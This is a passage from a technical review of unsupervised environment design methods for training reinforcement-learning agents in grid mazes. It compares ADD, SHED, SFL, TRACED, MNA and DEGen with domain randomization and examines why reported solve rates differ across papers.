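The version without guidance serves as a control, which CLUTR lacked. It uses the same diffusion model without the critic, and its students did no better than those trained on ordinary random levels. The extra 0.22 therefore comes from steering the generator towards high regret.

The comparison of ADD with domain randomization is also fair in most respects. Both students learned from all 250 million steps, so they made the same number of updates. A run took about 56 hours with ADD and 48 with random levels. ACCEL's student made fewer updates, and when Chung and colleagues halved ADD's training to compensate, ADD scored 0.72, the same as ACCEL.

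ADD had a higher solve rate than domain randomization on nine of the twelve mazes. Across the labyrinths, the branching mazes and PerfectMaze, ADD averaged 0.85 and domain randomization averaged 0.60. Across the rooms and corridors, the averages were 0.87 and 0.69. Domain randomization did better on Maze3, with 0.96 against ADD's 0.74.

The single-maze results need some caution because the table contains impossible figures. For example, it lists PAIRED's average solve rate on SixteenRooms as 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.41, but five solve rates that average 0.96 can't have a standard deviation above 0.09. If the figures for the overall means are correct, ADD's lead over domain randomization is more than three standard errors.

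Wall density is a bigger concern. ADD's mazes gained walls during training and ended with the second-highest wall count and the longest routes of any method. Chung and colleagues note that ACCEL's random edits also add walls, so the two best methods in their table both trained students in denser mazes than domain randomization did. The critic's benefit may come almost entirely from making the mazes denser.

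### ADD's rerun in TRACED

*TRACED*, which introduces a new level score for ACCEL, includes ADD as a baseline. ADD did worse than ACCEL, which the paper calls the strongest baseline. TRACED's method averaged about 0.70 on the twelve mazes and outperformed every baseline, so ADD's average must have been at most about 0.70, compared with 0.85 in the original ADD paper.

Much of this drop could be due to shorter training. The TRACED experiments ran 16 copies of the environment at once instead of 32, which halves the experience collected for each update. At 20,000 updates, ADD's student would have taken about 82 million steps, a third of the original 250 million. When Chung and colleagues cut training to 125 million steps in the original paper, ADD's score fell to 0.72. The rerun therefore doesn't contradict the original score, but it doesn't confirm ADD's lead over ACCEL either.

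ADD was also much slower in the rerun, taking 45 hours for 20,000 updates, compared with 27 for ACCEL and 12 for domain randomization. In 45 hours, a student training on random levels could have completed more than three times as many updates.

### SHED: teaching many students with few levels

All the methods so far train one student on a very large number of levels. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) examines how to train a student on only 50. Its method, SHED (Synthetically-enhanced Hierarchical Environment Design), trains a teacher on a series of students, each starting from scratch, so that the teacher can use its experience with earlier students to help later ones.

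Before choosing a level, SHED's teacher sees how well the current student does on a fixed set of evaluation levels, ten of them in the maze task. It picks a new training level, the student trains there, and the evaluation is repeated. The teacher's reward does not involve regret:

reward = total improvement on the evaluation levels − η · unevenness of the improvement

Unevenness is the standard deviation of the improvements divided by their mean, and η sets its weight. Suppose there are four evaluation levels. If the student improves by 0.2 on each, the unevenness is 0. If it improves by 0.8 on one and not at all on the others, the total improvement is still 0.8, but the unevenness is 2. The measure becomes extremely large when gains and losses nearly cancel out, which is a weakness.

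Each of the teacher's choices requires a full round of student training, so the teacher gathers real experience slowly. SHED, by Li and colleagues, supplements that experience with a diffusion model. Unlike ADD's, this model is trained to predict how a student's evaluation scores will change after training on a particular level. The teacher learns from these simulated outcomes as well as from real ones.

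In the maze task, the teacher sets the difficulty of the maze's size, structure and goal distance, and the area where the agent starts. ChatGPT then draws a matching maze, with instructions to include a route to the goal. The teacher therefore chooses four settings instead of placing walls across 169 cells.

Li and colleagues trained each teacher on 50 students in turn, for a total of about 2,500 levels, and compared the methods on the last student. Across five runs, SHED's students earned higher average rewards on the test mazes than those trained with domain randomization, PAIRED or ACCEL. Without its diffusion model, SHED only matched ACCEL.

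These results are weak evidence about performance on the standard test. The student sees a 3×3 patch instead of 7×7, and it is tested on small, medium and large mazes, a four-rooms layout and a corridor layout, but not on Labyrinth or SixteenRooms. The limit of 50 levels also puts domain randomization at a disadvantage, since its main strength is that it can generate endless levels with little computation. Placing walls cell by cell would give the teacher many more settings to control. Li and colleagues expect SHED to lose efficiency in that situation and think random levels may scale better.

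### Do learned generators beat random levels?

Of these four papers, only the ADD paper compares a learned generator with domain randomization on the standard mazes. The repaired versions of PAIRED can be compared with domain randomization indirectly at a 25-wall budget, because Jiang and colleagues tested domain randomization with that budget in 2021 and Mediratta and colleagues built on their code and settings. The table averages the eight mazes that appear in both papers.

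| Method, 25 walls | 2021 paper | 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| PLR⊥ | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Domain randomization | 0.38 | – |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | – | 0.35 |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus and one-way copying | – | 0.57 |

PAIRED and PLR⊥ scored almost the same in both papers, so it is reasonable to compare the 2021 result for domain randomization with the 2023 results. The entropy bonus alone brings PAIRED roughly level with random placement, which makes sense because the bonus pushes the generator towards placing things randomly. With both the bonus and copying, PAIRED scores about 0.2 higher than random placement. The lead is almost as large without the three mazes that both groups used for tuning.

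That result is encouraging for a generator that had lost to random levels two years earlier. However, random levels also look weakest with a budget of 25 walls, as the 50-wall results of 2021 showed. Scores can't be borrowed between papers in the same way for 0 to 60 walls, because ACCEL scored 0.88 in its original paper and only 0.61 in the 2023 paper.

Learned generators can therefore beat random levels on these mazes, but none has done so reliably. The best evidence is for ADD, which won in one set of five runs, though the random levels had fewer walls than its own. Repaired PAIRED appears to beat sparse random levels, but no single experiment has compared the two. As with ACCEL, the most useful missing baseline is random levels with matching wall counts. Work on generating levels has continued in 2026, including in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*.

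## Faster code, tuned baselines and new level scores, 2023 to 2026

Until 2023, the standard UED codebase was the one from the 2021 replay experiments. Training one student with it took about three to eighteen days, so few groups could train ten students per method, let alone ten for every combination of settings they wanted to try. Two new libraries, *minimax* and *JaxUED*, shortened a run to a few hours. Researchers could then retune the older methods, including domain randomization (DR), and compare new level scores against the retuned versions.

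### Running the mazes on the graphics processor

In the older code, the CPU ran the mazes while a graphics processor (GPU) updated the neural networks. Jiang and colleagues rewrote both parts in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code for GPUs and similar chips. They stored each maze as a fixed-size array, so a single operation could move the students in thousands of mazes at once. They also compiled the whole cycle of playing, scoring and learning to run on the GPU.

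| Mazes running at once | Steps per second, MiniGrid | Steps per second, *minimax* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 32 | 12,000 | 76,000 |
| 256 | 16,000 | 582,000 |
| 1,024 | 16,000 | 2 million |

The new version is hardly faster than MiniGrid on a single maze. Its advantage comes from running many mazes at once, and MiniGrid stops benefiting from this at about 256 mazes.

Whole training runs became faster too. On the same type of GPU, the time for 30,000 updates fell from 63 hours to 3 for DR, from 104 to 4 for ACCEL, from 119 to 5 for PLR⊥ and from 426 to 7 for PAIRED.

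Tuning needs many such runs. Jiang and colleagues considered six learning rates and trained five students for each setting they tried. Testing all six rates for PLR⊥ would take about 149 days on one GPU with the old code and about 6 days with the new. They adjusted up to eleven settings, not all of which apply to every method. They kept the combination with the best average on SixteenRooms, Labyrinth and Maze, three test layouts earlier groups had also used for tuning.

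The extra speed also revealed that solve rates depend on batch size, separately from how levels are chosen. When Jiang and colleagues raised the number of mazes per update from 32 to 2,048, solve rates on the held-out mazes rose significantly. Larger batches needed fewer updates to reach a given solve rate but more steps of play in total. Students trained for 30,000 updates in two different papers can therefore have very different amounts of experience.

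### Random levels in the two libraries

Samuel Coward, Michael Beukman and Jakob Foerster released *JaxUED* in 2024 as a simpler library whose algorithms are easy to read and modify. Both groups trained ten students per method and tested them on the same held-out mazes. The table gives mean solve rates.

| Method | *minimax* | *JaxUED*, up to 60 walls | *JaxUED*, up to 25 walls |
|---|---|---|---|
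| DR | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| PAIRED | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| PLR | – | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| PLR⊥ | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| ACCEL | 0.83 | 0.72 | – |

DR's results differ between the two libraries. In *minimax* it came last, more than 0.25 behind PLR⊥ and ACCEL and also behind PAIRED, which was run with the entropy bonus that Mediratta and colleagues introduced. PAIRED's lead over DR is direct evidence that a learned generator can beat random levels, but DR had scored 0.62 with the older code, almost the same as PAIRED's 0.63. The lead therefore depends on DR's lower score in the new library.

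In *JaxUED*, DR was competitive with every other method. With up to 60 walls, it scored 0.03 below the two best methods, which is less than 1.5 standard errors.

One reason may be that the two groups measured training differently. Jiang and colleagues compared students after equal numbers of updates, which gives PLR⊥ and ACCEL extra play. Coward and colleagues gave each method a budget of about 246 million steps and counted all play, whether or not the student learned from it. In the table, however, PAIRED had twice as many steps and ACCEL also exceeded the budget, to match earlier papers.

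Coward and colleagues also changed how DR handles unfinished episodes. The student plays for a fixed number of steps between updates, typically 256. If it needs 100 steps to solve each maze, it will be partway through its third episode when the update comes. The replay methods abandon that episode and start on a new batch of levels. DR in *JaxUED* lets the student finish the episode after the update, so the student also learns from how it ends. Coward and colleagues did not measure how much this change helped.

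The results with 25 walls are harder to reconcile with earlier work, in which replay had helped most with sparse levels. In 2021, PLR⊥ averaged 0.6 and DR 0.4. That advantage had disappeared in *JaxUED*, where DR scored higher than both versions of replay. *JaxUED* describes DR as significantly better than every other method with 25 walls. The means in the table clearly support this for PAIRED, but DR's lead over PLR is only about 1.4 standard errors.

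*JaxUED* quotes scores of 0.70 for *minimax*'s PLR⊥ and 0.73 for its ACCEL, while the revised *minimax* paper gives 0.82 and 0.83. Jiang and colleagues thank two researchers for finding important bugs in the first release, so the higher scores may come from corrected code.

### Whether the usual scores track regret

PLR and ACCEL approximate regret with positive value loss or MaxMC. Alexander Rutherford, Michael Beukman and colleagues examined these scores in *No Regrets*. They used JaxNav instead of the grid mazes. In this simulator, a robot with a laser range finder steers around obstacles.

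They took the best student from their PLR runs and collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. They then compared each level's scores with p, the student's solve rate on that level. MaxMC tended to rise slightly with p and did not pick out the levels that the student solved only sometimes. Positive value loss picked out those levels weakly, but it varied so much that mastered levels often ranked alongside them.

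Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause, because it has to predict the outcome from a partial view. An invented maze example shows how this could happen. Five solvable levels look alike from the start, and the value function predicts a return of 0.6 for each. Reaching the goal earns 0.9. The table gives each score at the first step, without discounting, and assumes the student makes enough attempts to succeed at least once on every level it can solve.

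| Solve rate p | True regret | Positive value loss, on average | MaxMC | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

Positive value loss is highest on the level with no regret because prediction errors raise the scores of easy levels. The student always solves that level, but the value function keeps predicting a lower return, so every success counts as better than predicted. If the predictions were exact, positive value loss would average 0.9 · p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the student solves the level. That average is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for a mastered level. MaxMC can't distinguish the mastered level from one the student solves once in ten attempts.

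The contents of the replay buffers fit this explanation. On average over training, the student already solved levels in PLR's buffer 84% of the time with MaxMC, and levels in ACCEL's buffer 97% of the time, so it had little left to learn from most replays.

Regret itself worked better than its substitutes for choosing levels. Rutherford and colleagues also tried choosing levels by the student's true failure rate, after removing every unsolvable level. In JaxNav, this did about as well as their own method, which suggests that the problem is how PLR and ACCEL estimate regret.

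### Sampling for learnability

Their own method, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), measures the solve rate directly and gives each level the score

learnability = p · (1 − p)

A level the student never solves scores 0 · 1 = 0. One it solves half the time scores 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25, the maximum, and one it solves nine times in ten scores 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09. Rutherford and colleagues interpret p as the chance that the student has a success to learn from and 1 − p as its room for improvement, so the product is a rough measure of expected improvement.

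Learnability does not estimate regret. It gives the same score to levels with solve rates of 0.1 and 0.9, although the first has nine times as much regret in the example above. SFL therefore lacks the minimax-regret guarantee of PLR⊥, though that guarantee is weak in practice. Like the older scores, learnability also misses solvable levels that the student has never solved, because it gives them a score of zero.

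In the mazes, SFL repeats this cycle:

1. The current student plays 25,000 random levels for 2,000 steps each, without learning. With a limit of 250 steps per episode, that gives it at least eight attempts at each level.
2. SFL computes p(1 − p) for every level and keeps the 1,000 highest.
3. For the next 100 updates, half of the training levels come from these 1,000 and half are new random levels.

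Over 4,500 updates, SFL uses about 2.25 billion steps to choose levels, while the student trains on about 295 million. Rutherford and colleagues report that the level-selection steps took negligible time in the mazes, because the simulator runs on the GPU and the student doesn't learn from them. SFL would be much harder to justify with a slow simulator.

The maze experiment used ten students per method and random levels with up to 60 walls. Rutherford and colleagues first tuned the learning algorithm for DR and then used the same settings for the other methods, so DR was not at a disadvantage. On the hand-designed mazes of the usual zero-shot test, most methods performed similarly, and SFL had no clear advantage.

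SFL did better in a new test of worst cases. Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 random solvable mazes and had each student play every maze ten times. They then retested each student on the mazes where it did worst, so that one unlucky set of attempts would not count against it. SFL's students solved significantly more of their worst mazes than students trained with any other method. When the researchers halved the maximum number of walls to 30, the methods performed very similarly.

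The worst-case test measures reliability more than transfer. Its mazes come from the same kind of random generator as DR's training levels, so none of them has the structure of a spiral or a perfect maze. SFL made students more reliable on difficult random mazes, but the experiment gives little reason to expect better results on Labyrinth.

### TRACED: prediction error and co-learnability

*TRACED*, by Geonwoo Cho and colleagues, keeps ACCEL's editing loop and positive value loss but adds two terms to the score. One comes from a separate neural network that learns to predict the student's next view from its current view and action. After an episode, TRACED computes

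difficulty = positive value loss + α · average prediction error

where α is 1 in the mazes. The reasoning is that regret depends partly on what happens after an action, which a value function can misjudge if the consequences are hard to predict.

Cho and colleagues present a theorem that adding the prediction error gives a tighter bound on how far the estimate can be from true regret, but their proof doesn't establish this. It shows only that one neglected part of regret is at most a constant times the prediction error. If that part is much smaller, or zero, adding the full amount makes the estimate worse. The case for the new term therefore has to come from experiments.

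The network can learn the simple, fixed rules of movement in the mazes, but it can't know which walls are about to come into view. Its prediction error is therefore likely to be low in an empty room and higher where the walls are dense or irregular. In the experiments, adding this error term to ACCEL made training mazes gain walls and longer routes much faster, which fits this interpretation. Denser training mazes could therefore explain TRACED's results, as they could ACCEL's.

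The other new term, co-learnability, is meant to identify levels that help the student with other levels. For a level i that the student plays in one round,

co-learnability of i = average of (old difficulty − new difficulty) over the levels replayed in the next round

Suppose the student replays four levels in the next round, and their difficulties change from 0.30, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.10 to 0.20, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.15. The drops are 0.10, 0, 0.15 and −0.05, and their average, 0.05, is level i's co-learnability. TRACED adds this to the level's difficulty, with a weight of 1 in the mazes, and ranks the levels by the total.

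Co-learnability assigns credit crudely. All the levels in the same round get the same score, even if only one of them helped. The old difficulty may also date from many rounds ago, in which case level i gets credit for everything the student has learned since then. Cho and colleagues describe the measure as a low-compute substitute for calculating each level's true contribution.

Ten students were trained per method and tested on twelve held-out mazes. The older methods were tested after 10,000 and 20,000 updates, but TRACED was stopped at 10,000. ADD steers a diffusion model towards high regret.

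| Method | Labyrinth, 10,000 updates | Labyrinth, 20,000 updates | Mean of twelve, 10,000 updates | Mean of twelve, 20,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| ADD | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| PLR⊥ | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| ACCEL | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| TRACED | 0.93 | – | 0.66 | – |

TRACED leads clearly at 10,000 updates. Its mean is 0.12 above ACCEL's, nearly three standard errors, and it succeeds in 93% of attempts on Labyrinth, compared with 10% for DR. But PLR⊥ reaches 92% on Labyrinth and a mean of 0.65 by 20,000 updates, so these early results mainly show that TRACED learns faster. It remains unknown whether its students also end up better. Cho and colleagues stopped early because solve rates fluctuated after peaking in longer runs of TRACED and ACCEL, with one student each.

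TRACED clearly outperforms DR even after allowing for its extra training steps. TRACED used 93 million steps and about 14 hours to reach 10,000 updates. DR reached 20,000 updates with slightly fewer steps and in slightly less time, but its mean was still only 0.41. When Cho and colleagues repeated the test with the usual 32 mazes at a time instead of 16, TRACED averaged 0.72 after 10,000 updates and ACCEL averaged 0.54.

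TRACED also did well on perfect mazes of 51×51 cells, solving 27% after 10,000 updates. ACCEL solved 9% at that point and 20% after 20,000.

It is less clear which new term is responsible. Cho and colleagues removed each in turn and published two tables of results, both with a mean of 0.70 for the full method.

| Version, 10,000 updates | One table | The other table |
|---|---|---|
| Full TRACED | 0.70 | 0.70 |
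| Without co-learnability | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Without prediction error | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The second table sets a term's weight to zero, which should be the same as removing the term. But prediction error accounts for most of the gain in one table, while co-learnability matters more in the other, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The full method did best in both tables, but the results are too inconsistent to rank its two parts.

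### Maximised negative advantage

Harry Mead, Bruno Lacerda and colleagues proposed a different score, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. They argue that positive value loss is the wrong measure because a hard level is one on which the student does worse than expected, while positive value loss counts only the steps from which it did better. MNA instead measures how much worse than expected the student does.

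At each step t, MNA looks n steps ahead and computes

E_n = reward collected over those n steps + V at the end of them

where V is the value function's prediction and later rewards count for slightly less. E_0 is simply the prediction at step t. MNA then compares the last of these estimates with the best one so far:

gap_n = max(E_0, E_1, …, E_n) − E_n

The first part of the gap stands for the best policy. If the predictions are accurate, a student that could reach the most promising point could have carried on from there, so the best policy must earn at least that much. The second part stands for what the current student is likely to earn. The level's score is

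MNA = C · average of gap_n over all steps and look-aheads

with less weight on longer look-aheads. C is 0 if the student has never solved the level and 1 otherwise. Without C, a sealed maze could score very high, since the value function may expect a success that never comes.

The five levels in the earlier example show the difference. The value function predicts 0.6 for each level, and the calculation again runs from the first step to the end of the episode. If the student fails, the best estimate is 0.6 and the last is 0, so the gap is 0.6. If it succeeds, the last estimate of 0.9 is also the best, so the gap is 0.

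| Solve rate p | True regret | Positive value loss, on average | MNA, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

MNA now ranks the levels correctly, except for the one the student never solves. With exact predictions, both scores in this example would average 0.9 · p(1 − p), because the student's results would exceed the predictions as much as they fell short of them. The scores differ only when the value function is wrong, in which case positive value loss favours levels that are easier than predicted, while MNA favours harder ones.

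### DEGen: building the maze as the student explores

Mead and colleagues also designed a new level generator. Unlike PAIRED's adversary, Dynamic Environment Generation for UED (DEGen) starts each episode with an unbuilt grid and fills in only the cells that come into the student's view:

1. The student appears at a random position and looks at the 5×5 patch in front of it.
2. The teacher, a neural network, fills each unbuilt cell in that patch with a wall, open floor or the goal. There can be only one goal.
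3. The student takes an action. If new cells come into view, the teacher fills those in too.
4. The teacher's reward for a choice is the part of the level score that builds up before its next choice.

The reward in step 4 arrives soon after the choice that may have caused it, so the teacher can more easily learn which walls made the maze difficult. The teacher also makes no choices about parts of the maze that the student never sees. The mazes vary because the student's path varies.

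DEGen's teacher fills in each level during the episode. If the student turns left, for example, the teacher can then make the left passage a dead end. This gives it more power than a teacher that must fix the layout in advance, though it can't change cells it has already filled.

Mead and colleagues trained eight students per method for 30,000 updates. They used much larger batches than the early papers, so with DR those updates take nearly 4 billion steps. The test set has eight fixed layouts, three of them versions of the same spiral. In the table, the name in brackets is the level score.

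| Layout | DR | SFL | PLR (MaxMC) | ACCEL (MaxMC) | PLR (MNA) | ACCEL (MNA) | DEGen (MNA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SixteenRooms | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SixteenRooms2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Labyrinth | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Labyrinth, flipped | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Labyrinth2 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
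| Maze | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze2 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Maze3 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

MNA raised the mean of both replay methods, PLR from 0.83 to 0.92 and ACCEL from 0.86 to 0.91, each by more than two standard errors. With positive value loss as the score, ACCEL reached 0.87 but PLR only 0.75, no better than random levels.

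DEGen has the highest mean, but it leads PLR with MNA by only about one standard error. Mead and colleagues report that training takes roughly four times as long with DEGen (26 hours) as with PLR (7 hours), and they suggest that replay may be the better choice when environments are this small.

DEGen needed both of its new ideas. A teacher that used MNA but built the whole maze in advance averaged 0.34, far below DR. DEGen with either of the older scores did no better than DR. PAIRED performed about as well as DR in these mazes.

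The methods now differ mainly on a few test mazes, which the overall averages don't show. After nearly 4 billion steps, students trained on random levels (DR) solve both sets of rooms every time and average 0.95 on the five layouts that aren't spirals. On the three spirals, DR averages 0.43 and DEGen 0.89. The spirals account for about 86% of the difference between the two methods' overall means.

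Extra walls in training should also help most with spirals, since a random generator capped at 60 walls can't build a spiral that fills the grid. Mead and colleagues mention no such cap for DEGen. To keep its levels varied, they instead penalize the teacher for straying from a fixed mixture in which walls and open floor each make up 48.5% of its choices. Across the whole grid, that mixture would produce about 82 walls. They don't report how many walls DEGen's levels contained, so they can't rule out that its students did better on spirals partly because they trained among more walls.

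The methods differed more on harder tasks. Mead and colleagues added a key and a locked door to the mazes, with test layouts where the student must find the key before it can reach the goal. Few random levels make the key necessary. With training mazes of the usual size, PLR with MaxMC averaged 0.29, DR 0.52, SFL 0.68, PLR with MNA 0.84 and DEGen 0.93. When the training area grew from 13×13 to 21×21 cells, DEGen averaged 0.80, but PLR and ACCEL with MNA fell to 0.43 and 0.31. This supports the concern from 2021 that random search would work poorly once useful levels became rare.

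MNA did worse than MaxMC in Sokoban, though, a puzzle in which the student pushes boxes onto marked cells. ACCEL solved 51% of the test puzzles with MaxMC and 21% with MNA. Mead and colleagues suggest that most solvable random Sokoban puzzles are already difficult, so prioritizing the hardest ones helps less.

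## Why the same method scores differently in different papers

Labyrinth is the same maze in every paper, but DR's score on it varies: 0.0 in 2020, 0.2 in 2021, 0.45 in 2022, 0.10 in 2025 and 0.51 in 2026. Each score column in the table lists DR, PLR⊥ and ACCEL, in that order. The papers average over different sets of mazes, so the last column gives a new average over six mazes that all but the 2020 paper report: SixteenRooms, SixteenRooms2, Labyrinth, Labyrinth2, Maze and Maze2.

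| Paper | Walls | Training length | Runs | Measure | Labyrinth | Paper's own mean | Six shared mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, Dennis and colleagues | 25 | 3 billion steps (PAIRED) | 5 | solve rate | 0.0 / – / – | – | – |
| 2021, Jiang and colleagues | 25 | 250 million steps | 10 | labelled return | 0.2 / 0.5 / – | 0.4 / 0.6 / – | 0.33 / 0.60 / – |
| 2022, Parker-Holder and colleagues | 0–60 | 20,000 updates | 5 | solve rate | 0.45 / 0.55 / 0.97 | 0.62 / 0.71 / 0.88 | 0.55 / 0.66 / 0.84 |
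| 2025, *TRACED* | up to 60 | 10,000 updates | 10 | solve rate | 0.10 / 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.23 / 0.45 / 0.54 | 0.15 / 0.43 / 0.54 |
| 2025, *TRACED* | up to 60 | 20,000 updates | 10 | solve rate | 0.58 / 0.92 / 0.80 | 0.41 / 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.68 / 0.68 |
| 2026, Mead and colleagues, MaxMC | probably up to 60 | 30,000 large updates | 8 | solve rate | 0.51 / 0.45 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.83 / 0.86 | 0.79 / 0.84 / 0.90 |
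| 2026, Mead and colleagues, positive value loss | probably up to 60 | 30,000 large updates | 8 | solve rate | 0.51 / 0.71 / 0.86 | 0.76 / 0.75 / 0.87 | 0.79 / 0.74 / 0.87 |

The 2022 figures for ACCEL come from the version that used DR's generator. The wall limit for 2026 is inferred from the *JaxUED* and SFL code, which Mead and colleagues used to build their baselines and which normally allows up to 60 walls. The difference in measure probably doesn't affect the scores, since the "returns" reported in 2021 look like solve rates.

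Training length explains much of the variation in the averages. DR's students had taken 82 million steps by 20,000 updates in the 2025 paper, and 3.9 billion by the end of training in the 2026 paper. Their average on the six shared mazes was 0.79 with the longer training, compared with 0.30 with the shorter. On Labyrinth, however, they scored 0.51 with the longer training and 0.58 with the shorter, so DR's results on that maze depend heavily on something other than the amount of training.

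### Equal updates or equal steps

Because PLR⊥ and ACCEL play some levels only to score them, equal numbers of updates can hide very different amounts of play.

The step counts in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* follow from its settings. For each batch of 8,192 steps that it learns from, PLR⊥ plays one more that it only scores. ACCEL, with its replay rate of 80%, adds a quarter of a batch of new levels and a full batch of edited ones. For 20,000 updates, the totals are:

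DR: 20,000 × 8,192 × 1 ≈ 164 million steps

PLR⊥: 20,000 × 8,192 × (1 + 1) ≈ 328 million steps

ACCEL: 20,000 × 8,192 × (1 + 0.25 + 1) ≈ 369 million steps

In 2021, Jiang and colleagues instead stopped every method at 250 million steps, so DR learned from twice as many steps as PLR⊥, whereas in the 2022 paper PLR⊥ took twice as many steps in the environment as DR.

*TRACED* reports results after 10,000 and 20,000 updates, so the same students can be compared at equal updates or at equal environment steps. PLR⊥ at 10,000 updates and DR at 20,000 had each taken 82 million steps.

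| Comparison | DR's mean | PLR⊥'s mean | PLR⊥'s lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 updates each | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 updates each | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 82 million steps each | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.04 |

Nearly all of PLR⊥'s lead over DR disappears when both train for the same number of steps, and the remaining 0.04 is less than one standard error. DR is also slightly ahead on Labyrinth, 0.58 to 0.50, and needed less computing time, about 12 hours to PLR⊥'s 15. ACCEL's lead over DR is larger. Its mean after 10,000 updates and 93 million steps was 0.54, which is 0.13, or about three standard errors, above DR's at 82 million steps.

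Researchers can reasonably compare methods at equal numbers of updates or equal numbers of environment steps. Equal updates make sense when playing takes little compute and learning takes most of it, as in a fast simulator, while equal steps make more sense when each step is hard to collect, as it would be on a real robot. A reader who sees "PLR⊥ beats DR by 0.24" needs to know which one the researchers held equal.

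It isn't always clear whether a paper's training budget counts only the student's updates or also the batches that were only scored. Mead and colleagues say they gave each method 30,000 student updates, yet a run took 11 hours with DR and only 7 with PLR. If PLR had played an extra batch for every update, it should have taken longer than DR, as it did in *minimax*. The times make more sense if the 30,000 includes batches that PLR only scored. Its students would then have learned from about half as many batches as DR's, which would make PLR's higher scores with MaxMC more impressive. A slower implementation of DR could also explain the times.

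### When students succeed or fail outright

The 2022 paper gives DR's solve rate on Labyrinth as 0.45 with a standard error of 0.23. The standard error measures how far the average would typically move if the researchers trained a new set of students. It equals the standard deviation of the students' scores divided by the square root of the number of students, which was five here.

Five students with solve rates of 1, 1, 0.25, 0 and 0 produce exactly these figures:

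average = (1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.45

spread = √[(0.55² + 0.55² + 0.20² + 0.45² + 0.45²) / 4] = 0.512

standard error = 0.512 / √5 = 0.229

Five DR students averaged a 0.45 solve rate on Labyrinth, with a reported standard error of 0.23. Five solve rates with that average can't have a standard error above 0.229, so the scores must have been split almost as widely as possible. Two students must have solved the maze almost every time, while the other three students' solve rates added up to only about 0.25. The typical student therefore either learned the maze or didn't, rather than solving it 45% of the time.

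PLR⊥'s 2022 result on Labyrinth, 0.55 ± 0.23, is consistent with five students scoring 1, 1, 0.75, 0 and 0. DR's mean was 0.1 lower, a gap that would close if one student's score changed by 0.5.

When a table averages solve rates across students, the standard error equals the average only if a single student scored above zero, because solve rates can't be negative. In 2025, DR scored 0.10 ± 0.10 on Labyrinth with ten students after 10,000 updates, so one student had learned to solve the maze nearly every time and the other nine almost never solved it. By 20,000 updates the score was 0.58 ± 0.16, about what six successful students and four unsuccessful ones would give. The increase probably means that about five more students had learned to solve the spiral maze, not that the method suddenly improved.

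Small groups of such students give erratic averages. Suppose training has a 50% chance of producing a student that always solves Labyrinth, and otherwise produces one that never does. With five students, the average solve rate will be 0.2 or lower, or 0.8 or higher, in three experiments out of eight. With ten students, this still happens about one time in nine. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 100 students.

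Seen this way, several of DR's scores on Labyrinth are consistent with each other. The 2020 score of 0.0 and the 2021 score of 0.2 both came from training with 25 walls. If each student has a one-in-five chance of learning the maze, all five students in a group will fail about a third of the time, so the two scores are compatible. The 2021 and 2022 scores differ by 0.25, about one standard error, which is too small a difference to show whether the higher wall count helped. The 2025 score of 0.10 does stand out, but those students had trained for only 41 million steps.

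A method's scores can also differ within a single paper. *TRACED* has two tables of ACCEL's results at 10,000 updates. On Labyrinth2, ACCEL scores 0.52 in the main table and 0.88 in the ablation table. The main table uses ten students, but the paper gives the number for the ablation as five in one place and ten in another. If the ablation used five of the original ten students, the other five must have averaged 0.16. On SmallCorridor, ACCEL scores higher in the main table, with 0.37 compared to 0.03 in the ablation.

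The variation also persists with more training. Between 10,000 and 20,000 updates, the average for the ten ACCEL students in the main table fell on three of the twelve mazes, including from 0.44 to 0.25 on LargeCorridor. A researcher who stops training at a different point may therefore get a different ranking for some mazes. Li, Li and Varakantham (2025) also name large differences between runs as a weakness of both PLR and ACCEL in *Marginal Benefit Driven RL Teacher for Unsupervised Environment Design*.

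### Significance on one maze and on twelve

ACCEL's lead on Labyrinth in 2022 looks decisive: 0.97 ± 0.03, against 0.55 ± 0.23 for PLR⊥. Welch's t-test, which both the 2021 and 2022 papers use, checks whether a gap between two averages is large for the spread of the scores. It divides the gap by the combined standard error:

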